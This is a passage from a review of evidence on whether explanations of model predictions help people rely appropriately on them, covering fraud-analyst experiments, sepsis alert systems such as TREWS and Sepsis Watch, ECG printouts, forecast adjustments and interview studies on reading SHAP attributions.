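Participants who received the fullest explanation followed the algorithm least, and the difference from those who received only general information was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Participants who saw only how the algorithm worked showed a smaller drop, which could be chance. Nearly everyone would have earned more by following the recommendations, so the fullest explanation increased under-reliance.

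Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who understood the calculation thought they could do it better themselves. This is plausible, but it rests on participants' comments, and the experiment didn't test it. Whatever the reason, the result is a problem for the hope that faithful explanations will lead to appropriate reliance, because people followed the algorithm less when they were told what it really did. In the lemonade stand experiment, invented explanations seem to have kept people following the advice.

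Trust and reliance also moved in opposite directions. Participants followed the algorithm more often in the uncertain version than in the stable one (48 against 38 percent) but trusted it less (3.8 against 4.8). They may have followed it anyway because they had even less confidence in their own orders. They also followed it less as the days went on, perhaps because they judged it by each day's error rather than its accumulated profit.

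The running profit totals address this problem because good and bad luck partly cancel out over time. The group shown these totals had the highest trust in the algorithm, but did not use it significantly more than the group given only general information. The researchers recruited the group shown the totals four months after the others, so it may have differed in other ways. Still, a running comparison of results gives people evidence about whether to follow the algorithm, which a description of how it works does not.

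Altintas and colleagues also describe a field experiment at a retailer that was replacing a readable stock-ordering model with an opaque neural network. Staff used the neural network more, and interviews suggested that managers had used the readable model's explanations to confirm what they already believed. However, the two systems also differed in ways other than readability, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference in use.

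### Fraud analysts and a fair comparison

Professionals took part in two experiments on card fraud at an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score, and analysts review the purchases with intermediate scores. They use details such as the delivery address and the history of the card or account. In both experiments, three analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs that had affected the score most, as identified by SHAP or one of two similar methods.

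Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first experiment on a sample in which half of the purchases were fraudulent. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated it with the same analysts but at the real fraud rate of 15 percent. They also let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and added explanations made of random or irrelevant inputs.

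| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, half fraudulent | Accuracy, 15% fraudulent | Revenue lost, 15% fraudulent | Time per case, 15% fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With a real explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |
| With a random or irrelevant explanation | not tested | 81.2–82.7% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 s |

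In the first experiment, analysts were less accurate when they saw the score. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not significant. In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy, and adding explanations had no measurable effect except to increase the time taken.

Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because approving every purchase would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated lost revenue. They calculated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it may attract. Blocking a legitimate one costs $80, because the customer may pay another way but may also not come back. If fraudulent and legitimate purchases are of similar size, approving everything would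 lose about 13 percent of the possible revenue. The analysts lost between 9 and 12 percent, with no significant difference between the score alone and the score with an explanation.

The explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 27 to 36 percent with real explanations, but they didn't pass fewer cases to a senior colleague. With random or irrelevant explanations, their confidence dropped back and they rated the information as much worse. Although they could evidently recognise nonsensical explanations, this didn't help their decisions, which were about as good with nonsense as with real explanations.

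The analysts caught 49 percent of the frauds with the score alone, but only 38 to 41 percent with real explanations and 30 to 39 percent with meaningless ones. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the differences could be due to chance. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, and the analysts may have become more lenient as the weeks passed. The pattern deserves a larger study because, if the drop is real, any list of reasons beside a score may make people less likely to stop a fraudulent purchase.

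The evidence on prices and investment-like decisions comes from students and online workers, and the evidence on fraud comes from the same three people, who took part twice. None of these experiments tested professional traders or credit officers.

### The missing experiments in energy

Electricity and gas companies depend on forecasts of load and of solar and wind output. Yet no published experiment seems to have given grid operators, control-room staff, energy managers or households the same model output with and without an explanation and recorded what they did. In finance and retail, seven studies measured decisions about explained forecasts or scores, counting the retailer's field experiment.

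The closest evidence from energy is a case from British Gas. Two of the company's analysts described it in 1982, and Goodwin and colleagues retell it in their commentary. The analysts had built a model that forecast daily gas demand from the day of the week, the previous day's demand and the temperature forecast. It was very accurate on most days, but the operating staff didn't believe it was performing well. They remembered its occasional large errors and tended to forget how accurate it usually was.

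The commentary attributes the distrust partly to the staff not understanding the model. It also notes that large errors were expensive, so avoiding them mattered more to the staff than small improvements on ordinary days. Their distrust may therefore have been partly reasonable. A list of inputs would have helped them when the temperature forecast was obviously wrong, but it would not have warned them about something the model didn't include, such as a large factory closing for the day.

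Opinions about forecasts are easier to collect than data on the decisions people make with them. Önkal and colleagues surveyed 134 practising forecasters in Turkey, from several industries, about what affects their trust in a forecast. Those who considered themselves more expert gave more weight to knowing the statistical technique behind it. Sidery (2025), in *Explainability*, goes further and calls explainability "a requirement for trust in forecasts". Even if that is true, we would still need to know whether operators make better decisions with an explained forecast. An example plot is not evidence that they do, because it shows only that software can produce an explanation of one forecast.

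So the claim that explanations help energy operators is untested, which is different from having been disproved. Results from other fields suggest that the answer will depend on the task:

- Load, solar and wind forecasts. Nobody can verify tomorrow's load today, but an operator can check the inputs. If the forecast depends heavily on a clear sky and the latest satellite picture shows fog, the operator has a good reason to reduce it.
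- Fault detection. If a model flags a pump and names the sensor that triggered the alarm, a technician can inspect both. An explanation that tells the technician where to look could save time even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning well.
- Grid control. If a model recommends switching a power line off, operators can simulate the effect on the rest of the network first. The simulation tests the recommendation directly, so it is probably more useful than a list of the inputs that led to it.

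Experiments with operators would also have to separate the forecast from the decision. Goodwin and colleagues warn that organisations sometimes confuse the two. An operator who fully accepts a forecast load of 1,000 megawatts may still schedule 1,050 because a shortage is far worse than a surplus. Measuring only the difference between the forecast and the scheduled amount would misclassify this as under-reliance.

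To choose that margin, an operator needs to know how uncertain the forecast is, which a list of reasons doesn't show. *Anchors aweigh?*, by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, compared several ways for central banks to show uncertainty in their forecasts. Fan charts, which use shaded bands to show the range of likely values, were best at conveying both the expected value and the uncertainty. Nobody seems to have compared such a chart with an attribution in a control room.

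### How the sectors differ from medicine

The same explanation could work differently in each sector, because people differ in what they can check and what they learn afterwards.

| Output | Who can check it before acting | When the truth arrives | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack on an ECG | A cardiologist, partly, from the trace | Usually within hours, after further tests | Death or heart damage if missed, a needless procedure if false |
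| Risk of deterioration within 48 hours | Nobody, though staff can check the readings | Within two days, unless treatment changes the outcome | Delayed treatment, or wasted staff time |
| Share price next week | Nobody | In a week, but one result reveals little about skill | Money, depending on the size of the investment |
| Suspected card fraud | An analyst, partly, or a colleague who contacts the customer | When the card's owner disputes the charge, possibly never if the purchase is blocked | Goods and fees, or a lost customer |
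| Electricity load tomorrow | Nobody, though operators can check the weather and calendar | The next day | Usually the price of extra power, rarely a blackout |

Acting on a fraud alert, like acting on a clinical warning, can hide whether the alert was right. When an analyst blocks a purchase, no disputed charge follows, so the retailer may never learn whether the purchase was fraudulent.

An operator's decision rarely changes how much electricity people use, so a utility can usually check a load forecast against actual demand. If it recorded the operator's first estimate, the model's forecast and the operator's final figure, it would know the next day which had been closest. It could then work out whether operators gave the model more weight on the days when its forecast was more accurate. Private investors could keep the same record, because their trades hardly affect prices, but for years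 their results would mostly reflect luck.

However, because most days on a grid are ordinary, frequent feedback mainly teaches operators that the model is reliable. The expensive errors come on rare days, such as during an extreme cold spell, when the model has little similar data to learn from and operators have rarely seen it fail.

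## Observation of systems in use

Hospital and company records show how people behave when they use a system at work, and they can cover hundreds of thousands of cases. These people see the system's alerts week after week, often when they are tired and other patients are waiting. Their mistakes can harm patients, whereas people in an experiment know that no patient is at risk.

But records rarely show what an explanation contributed, because users usually see it together with the alert, as the anaesthetists did with Prescience. If patients do better after a hospital installs a system, the staff training or the extra attention to the disease could also be the cause. To isolate the explanation's effect, a hospital would have to give some staff the alert alone, and none of the hospitals described here did so.

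### A sepsis warning with starred readings

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. When the risk is high, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. Clicking it opens a page with the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the treatments already under way, and a list of the readings the model used, with the most important starred. The software chooses which readings to star by occlusion, replacing each with the population average, so two readings that carry the same information can both go unstarred.

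*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them, and clinicians recorded a judgement on 89 percent of the flagged visits. The researchers later applied a set of criteria to the records to decide which patients had had sepsis. The paper's totals imply the following split.

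| By the later criteria | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician did not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5,388 (71%) | about 2,200 (29%) |
| No sepsis | about 5,300 (25%) | about 15,400 (75%) |

Clinicians did not accept every alert. They confirmed alerts nearly three times as often for patients who had sepsis as for those who didn't. However, the criteria for sepsis depend partly on the clinicians' own orders. A doctor who confirms an alert will usually order tests and antibiotics, which count as signs of a suspected infection and make the patient more likely to qualify as a sepsis case. The difference in confirmation rates therefore makes clinicians look somewhat better at judging alerts than they were. Nobody recorded what clinicians thought before they saw the alerts, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from the data.

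About half of the confirmed alerts were for patients who did not meet the criteria. Some of those patients may have had sepsis that the criteria missed, and others may have received antibiotics they didn't need because a clinician over-relied on the alert. Henry and colleagues could not measure over-prescription and left it to future research, so the study provides much more evidence on the benefits of following alerts than on the harm.

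The study has better data on under-reliance. Its sample was 2,463 sepsis patients who went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics and whose alert a clinician had judged within three hours. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29 percent. They were more likely to do so when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, was younger or was severely ill in other ways, and during evening and night shifts. On the page, clinicians judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so some dismissals may have been right at the time. Still, a warning is most useful when the usual symptoms are missing, which is when clinicians were more likely to dismiss it. The starred list may not help much in such cases, because a clinician who checks it for a fever and finds none has another reason to dismiss the alert.

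Henry and colleagues suggest that showing the context of each alert may have encouraged clinicians to respond. They also credit the system's accuracy, its low number of alerts and its place in the ordinary patient record. Any of these could be the main reason clinicians responded.

### Did acting on the alerts save lives?

When a clinician confirmed an alert within three hours, the patient's first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner (95% interval 1.66 to 2.00) than when the clinician dismissed the alert or did not judge it in time. Part of this difference is to be expected whatever the software shows, because doctors order antibiotics when they think a patient has sepsis and usually wait when they don't.

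The companion study of outcomes, published in 2022, has a similar problem. According to Healthcare Dive, sepsis patients were 18 percent less likely to die in hospital when a clinician acted on the alert in time, and they had less organ failure and shorter stays. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on sepsis models, calls this a trial that showed reduced mortality. But the clinicians' responses determined which group a patient was in. They dismissed more alerts for patients who were severely ill in other ways, and such patients are more likely to die even if the alert makes no difference. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. The result is encouraging evidence for the alert, but it doesn't tell us whether the stars helped.

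Bayesian Health now sells TREWS commercially and pays a share of its revenue to Johns Hopkins and to two of the adoption study's authors. By September 2025, thirteen hospitals run by the Cleveland Clinic (2025) were using the company's software, with more to follow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the product on 30 April 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Under the terms reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), clinicians may not use the software as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, had approved an additional payment for hospitals that use it.

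Suchi Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, says in Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* that the product summarises why it flagged each patient. Wider use alone therefore won't show what the reasons add. Such products rarely have outcome data of any kind. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised had links to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death or readmission.

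### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the hospitals. None of them fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether readings had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done, but it had learned combinations of signs from past patients. This didn't stop them from using it. They did not think knowing the model's logic in a particular case would change their decision, and they had little time to explore features such as the stars.

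The clinicians' trust in the system came from watching it with different kinds of patients, from colleagues' recommendations, and from studies of its accuracy. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled the physician's own. The clinicians could also question the developers and ask for changes.

After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This change probably did more for appropriate reliance than the stars, because a clinician who went to the bedside could then find something to confirm or contradict the alert. This is verification in Fok and Weld's sense, but it meant that warnings came later.

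Learning from experience can be biased, though. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some clinicians mentioned seeing a patient turn out to have sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. Such cases are memorable, but unnecessary treatment is much harder to notice, because a patient who receives antibiotics they didn't need usually goes home well and the alert seems to have worked. Over the years, staff could come to accept alerts more readily than the system's accuracy justifies. Several interviewees worried about over-reliance, and one said they had seen colleagues stop assessing patients once a tool told them what to do.

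The interviewees had all used the system for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, so the sample probably leaves out people who disliked it. Physicians said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but didn't sway them. Their accounts are weak evidence of how much the alerts influenced them, because people can be poor judges of what has swayed them.

### Sepsis Watch, which gives no reasons

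*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes a sepsis system that Duke University's hospital built without explanations of its predictions. A neural network calculates each emergency patient's risk every hour. A specially trained nurse watches the results on a tablet and phones the emergency physician about each high-risk patient. The physician decides whether to treat. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a later interview study, the designers replaced the exact risk with three colours to make the display easier to read.

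The team left explanations out because users could not have followed the network's calculations reliably, experts disagree about what sepsis is, and the regulations call for much the same treatment whatever the cause. The team also took the reliabilist view, citing the laboratory tests that doctors use without knowing how they work.

So the team tried to earn trust in other ways. They trained the model on data from the hospital's own patients, ran it silently for three months before launch, and presented its failures as well as its successes at staff meetings. A committee of hospital leaders met monthly to deal with complaints. An outside board oversaw safety, and the team discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a medicine label, which lists the model's accuracy, the situations in which nobody had tested it and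 the signs that staff should stop using it. They included a statement that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

At the threshold for a high-risk warning, only about one in five flagged patients was a true case. A physician who knows this has good reason to examine the patient before treating. Knowing how often warnings are correct could therefore support appropriate reliance in a way that a list of inputs can't.

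The physicians still received some reasons for the warnings. The nurses began to read the patient's chart before phoning so that they could answer the physician's questions, a step nobody had designed. Each warning therefore came with a nurse's account of the patient, based on a second reading of the data rather than on the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs don't need explaining but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. A nurse who reads a chart because a tablet shows red may find supporting evidence too easily, but can at least notice when the warning makes no sense.

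The argument that training and accountability built trust comes from the team that built the system, although an independently funded anthropologist contributed interviews and observations. Staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted. The paper doesn't report how often physicians accepted right and wrong warnings before and after, so we can't tell whether their trust became more appropriate. It shows that a hospital can bring an unexplained model into routine use, but not that an explanation would have been useless, since nobody at Duke had one.

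### The Epic model and circular agreement

Hospitals around the world have used a sepsis model supplied by Epic, an electronic health records company. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* summarises outside evaluations of the model. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. That figure fell to 63 percent with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUCs, in which case 53 percent is barely better than guessing.

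According to the commentary, the model had learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion. This matters for reliance because the agreement between doctor and model is then circular. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order raises the score, and the doctor takes the high score as a second opinion. A faithful explanation could help if it put the doctor's own order at the top of the list of reasons, because an alert doctor might then realise that the model had added nothing. But in the Michigan trial, the explanations for the biased chest X-ray models also showed visibly bad reasons, and clinicians didn't benefit from seeing them.

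At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes TREWS's better result largely to its developers' work with nurses and doctors from the start, though it notes that the two systems differ in many other ways. False alarms alone may explain the gap. About a quarter of TREWS alerts were for patients who met the sepsis criteria, while Henry and colleagues cite a precision of 2.4 percent for a widely used system they don't name. Ignoring most alerts from a system that imprecise is close to appropriate. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of professionals' views on such alerts, lists opaque algorithms, frequent false alarms and low precision among the reasons for poor trust.

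The Epic model also missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe. They call this "AI omission trust" and point out that it goes unrecorded, because a missed diagnosis is documented only as a clinician's oversight. They offer the idea as a hypothesis, without new data.

How misleading such reassurance is depends on the system. In the TREWS data, 2.1 percent of all visits involved sepsis, compared with about 0.4 percent of the visits without an alert. The absence of an alert was therefore evidence against sepsis, and a clinician could reasonably give it some weight. It becomes dangerous when a clinician has another reason to worry but dismisses the concern because there was no alert. The study can't show how often this happened in the 1,772 sepsis visits that TREWS missed,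 because clinicians had no alert to confirm or dismiss.

### Printed ECG readings and heat maps

ECG machines have printed a suggested diagnosis beside the trace for decades, so they are one of the oldest sources of evidence on automated advice in medicine. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 2,298 ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients, or 24 percent, the physician who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the mistake. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including anti-clotting drugs, which can cause serious bleeding.

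So physicians caught about three-quarters of the errors, counted by patient, but hospital records can't show how many of the rest they would have made unaided. *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) offers an estimate from an experiment in which residents read ECGs with and without the computer's printed diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, residents agreed with it 68 percent of the time if they could see it and 35 percent of the time if they couldn't, so they would have made about half of these errors without it. Their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent with a wrong printout, a drop that chance could explain in a study of that size, and rose from 53 to 68 percent with a correct one.

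Current products add a heat map to the diagnosis. In PMcardio, the user sees the result first and can then press a button to open the heat map, which shades the signal and gives a score for each lead. The model works on 2.5-second segments. Only some subscriptions include the feature. Powerful Medical also recommends it as a teaching aid for less experienced clinicians, but they are the least able to tell when the heat map marks the wrong part of the signal.

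The company reports that with PMcardio, a heart centre in Aalst, Belgium, had 68 percent fewer false alarms for heart attacks and a 34 percent shorter time from ECG to treatment. Those results concern the whole product, and the company cites no study of whether clinicians make better decisions with the heat map than without it. The company is well placed to run one because the heat map opens separately from the diagnosis. Simply comparing users who open the heat map with those who don't would be misleading, since people probably open it more often for difficult cases.

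### When planners change a forecast

Companies that forecast demand often keep better records for studying systems in use than hospitals do. The software produces a forecast, a planner may change it, and sales later show which figure was closer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average.

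Large changes that planners made to the software's forecasts tended to improve them, while small ones often made them worse. Planners probably made large changes when they had information the software lacked, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a big customer, and small ones in response to noise. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

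This is unusually direct evidence on when to overrule a model. Planners should probably adjust a forecast when they have specific outside information, but not when it just looks slightly low to them. Although the study didn't test this, an explanation could help planners follow that rule by showing what the forecast already includes, so that they don't add the effect of a promotion twice.

The records contain the software's forecast and the final one, but not what the planner would have predicted alone, so researchers can't calculate the weight of advice. Sales are also an imperfect measure of demand. If a planner cuts a forecast and the shop runs out of stock, sales will be lower than demand, and the cut will look more accurate than it was.

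### Late in the shift

Reading an explanation takes time and attention, and staff have less of both as a shift goes on. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) summarises a four-week trial of an emergency-department tool built on several language models. The trial included 1,138 patients in two units, one of which had the tool. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the tool fell from 68 to 30 percent of cases over the four weeks.

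Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28 percent (95% interval 17 to 38). If a physician used it for 68 percent of patients at the start of a shift, that share would fall to about 36 percent after four hours and 13 percent after eight.

Yesil attributes the falling use to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the decline within a shift, as could a growing queue of patients. It doesn't explain the decline from week to week, because physicians start each week's shifts as fresh as the last. They may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or decided that it wasn't worth the effort. That decision may have been right, because patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Physicians also used the tool selectively, and the odds of use were roughly three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation.

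The tool does not read signals, and the trial measured whether physicians opened it, not whether they followed good advice and rejected bad advice. But the pattern resembles the TREWS data, in which clinicians dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night. An explanation that requires an extra click, like PMcardio's heat map, may go unread during the hours when staff are most likely to miss an error, and experiments with rested volunteers would not detect this.

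## What users say and whether they can read attributions

Usage records can show that physicians stopped opening a tool, but researchers have to ask them to find out why. Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians who had used TREWS for at least six months. Most other interview studies have asked people about a system they had only seen as a prototype or heard described.

### When clinicians want an explanation

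For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive-care units. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning score. Next to each prediction, it listed the three factors that had contributed most.

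Six of the 14 said that the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse saw less need for one when the software suggests a bed for a patient than when it distinguishes pneumonia from another lung disease. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Two said junior staff need them more than senior staff do. However, junior staff are also less able to check them. These numbers count only the people who raised each point, so others may agree.

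Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians get to know it. This is plausible, and the TREWS interviews suggest the same. But Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person only once, and none of the participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work, so the conclusion rests partly on clinicians' predictions about their own future behaviour.

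### Explanations that match the clinician's own view

Twelve of the 14 said they would trust the tool more if it agreed with their own view of what is wrong with the patient and why. Seven wanted the explanation itself to fit that view.

That wish is understandable, but it conflicts with using explanations to catch mistakes. If a doctor wrongly suspects sepsis and the model makes the same mistake, an explanation that lists fever and a fast pulse first will fit the doctor's view. If the model is right instead, a faithful explanation will often clash with that view, giving the doctor a reason to reconsider. Four participants seemed to recognise this, saying that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

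The interviewers also showed explanations from two methods for the same prediction. For one patient, one method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the other left it out. Participants weren't very concerned, as long as the alert was right. Twelve said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, and an imperfect list does limited harm if it is only used that way.

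However, every alert in the exercise was correct, so participants never had to decide whether to believe a false one. Clinicians at the bedside can't apply the condition "as long as the alert is right", because they are still trying to find out whether it is.

### Accuracy before explanation

For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians who read ECGs, including cardiologists, emergency doctors and general practitioners. Most did not mind whether they could understand how an algorithm reached its decision, provided the algorithm was highly accurate. One emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less", because staff already have too much to take in.

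The researchers defined explainability as the ability to understand every step between input and output, which is far more than a heat map offers. Participants liked the ECGs they saw, which were coloured by the length of the QT interval (from the start of the main spike to the end of the T wave), with warm colours for an abnormally long one. So the study doesn't show that clinicians are indifferent to visual explanations.

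One participant said that colouring part of the trace shows that the system has spotted something, and that this "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". If an explanation adds weight whether or not the conclusion is right, it could raise RAIR and lower RSR. Another participant worried that attention to a marked area would mean neglecting the rest of the trace.

The same clinicians were scathing about the diagnoses that ECG machines print today. One called them "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned in training to ignore them. Yet in the hospital records that Bogun and colleagues reviewed, physicians failed to correct the computer's mistake for about a quarter of the patients. Those records are two decades older than the interviews, so they don't directly contradict what the clinicians said, but people who say they distrust a system may still follow it.

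*AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou, 2024) reports interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about cardiotocography, a recording of the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. None of the participants had used OxSys, but they heard a short description of it. OxSys is a system under development that uses data from 60,000 births to estimate risk from the recording and other clinical information.

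They too put accuracy first. Several wanted a single risk score that combined the heart trace with facts such as the mother's temperature and the progress of labour. They also wanted to know how the developers had built the system, which is different from having each output explained. They expected to remain responsible for decisions, and one obstetrician remarked that nobody could tell a court, "Oh the computer told me it's okay."

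Putting accuracy first makes sense when a hospital is choosing a system. But accuracy is an average over many labours, so it doesn't help a midwife decide whether to believe the warning on the screen, and clinicians are legally responsible for each labour. As the system improves, they get less practice at catching its mistakes, although they would still be held responsible for them.

### Guidance on use

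In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about how a model works than about how to use its output. They wanted to know the model's limits, which patients it suits and how much weight to give its output against their own judgement. The AI experts tended to think first of performance figures. One doubted whether doctors who know what an AUC is also realise that a model can predict better for some groups of patients than for others.

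A clinician who knows that a model performs badly in patients with pacemakers has a reason to overrule it for such a patient. An overall AUC or a list of important inputs doesn't give the clinician that reason.

Some clinicians had learned about a model by trying different inputs. One said they would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old, to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. This is an informal counterfactual explanation. It shows how the model behaves, but a fit 80-year-old may differ from a typical 70-year-old in ways the model can't take into account. People can also keep changing the inputs until they get the answer they wanted. Clinicians can hardly run this kind of experiment on a signal such as an ECG, because they can't edit it by hand as they can an age. Developers would have to provide a control that, for example, flattens the ST segment.

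Only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part. In the original interviews, clinicians had also been asked what information they wanted, which steered their answers towards information.

### Can clinicians read SHAP values?

Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested whether clinicians understood an attribution. The tool is almost certainly Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, since several of the paper's authors, including Watson, have worked for the company. According to MedTech Dive, it uses 22 measurements, such as breathing rate, blood pressure and white blood cell count, to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours.

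Fifteen nurses and 15 physicians or other providers each completed eight assessments, in which they saw the tool's screen for real patients with and without SHAP values. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, or 98 percent (95% interval 95 to 99). In all 240 they said the values had improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values.

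These figures show that clinicians can learn to read such a chart. But participants reported better understanding in every assessment, including the five in which they had misread the values, so their self-reports can't be used to tell whether they read the chart correctly.

Users can also read the values correctly without making better decisions. Suppose the model wrongly gives a patient a high risk of sepsis, mainly because of a raised white blood cell count that is due to steroid treatment. A nurse who reports that the white cell count contributed most has read the chart correctly. To catch the error, the nurse also has to know about the steroids, remember that they raise the count and conclude that the risk score is too high. A group could therefore score 100 percent on reading the chart and still have an RSR of zero.

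The study measured understanding and preference, not diagnoses or treatment. It gives the company good reason to include SHAP values if clinicians want them, but no evidence that patients would benefit.

### What data scientists missed

Data scientists ought to find attributions easier to interpret than nurses do. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation software on a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. Everyone received a printed tutorial. The researchers had planted several faults in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to them.

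| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average age | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Ways to improve the model, judging from 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

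The researchers changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. A participant who trusted the plot might have concluded that 38-year-olds earn unusually well. Participants did much better on the problem of old data, but the researchers had asked them directly whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work.

Only three of the 11 participants noticed the problem with the duplicated education input, although it was the only duplicated column in the table. The problem is especially relevant to time series, because neighbouring readings in a signal can also contain the same information and split the attribution between them.

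Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the plots showed. Participants also tended to favour deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious or when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced participants were less inclined to do this.

The study had no group without the plots, so its results can't show that the software made anyone worse at finding faults. They do show that trained people can look at a plot of a fault and not recognise it. Kaur (2024) cites several studies with similar findings among practitioners and lay users. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, novices explored such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more efficient and cautious.

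### Easy to read and easy to over-read

The sepsis clinicians almost never misread an attribution, while the data scientists often did, most likely because the two studies tested different skills. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested both skills in the same 200 online participants, using four kinds of explanation, all faithful to a simple model. For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and another about something it did not. For example, a counterfactual explanation shows which inputs would have to change to alter the prediction, but not which inputs matter most to the model.

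Participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation conveyed than what it left out. A ranking of inputs by importance was one of the two kinds of explanation they understood best, but also one of the two from which they most readily drew unsupported conclusions. Participants who drew these conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

A test for the sepsis screen should therefore include questions that the SHAP values can't answer, such as whether lowering a patient's white cell count would lower their risk, or whether a sensible list of factors means that the risk score is right. The way attributions work can lead clinicians to misread them on both points, even if they read the chart well.

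### Heat maps on signals and counterfactual explanations

No published study seems to have tested whether clinicians, grid operators or traders understand what a heat map on a signal does and doesn't show. The Prenosis test used a short list of measurements, which is much easier to read than a coloured trace.

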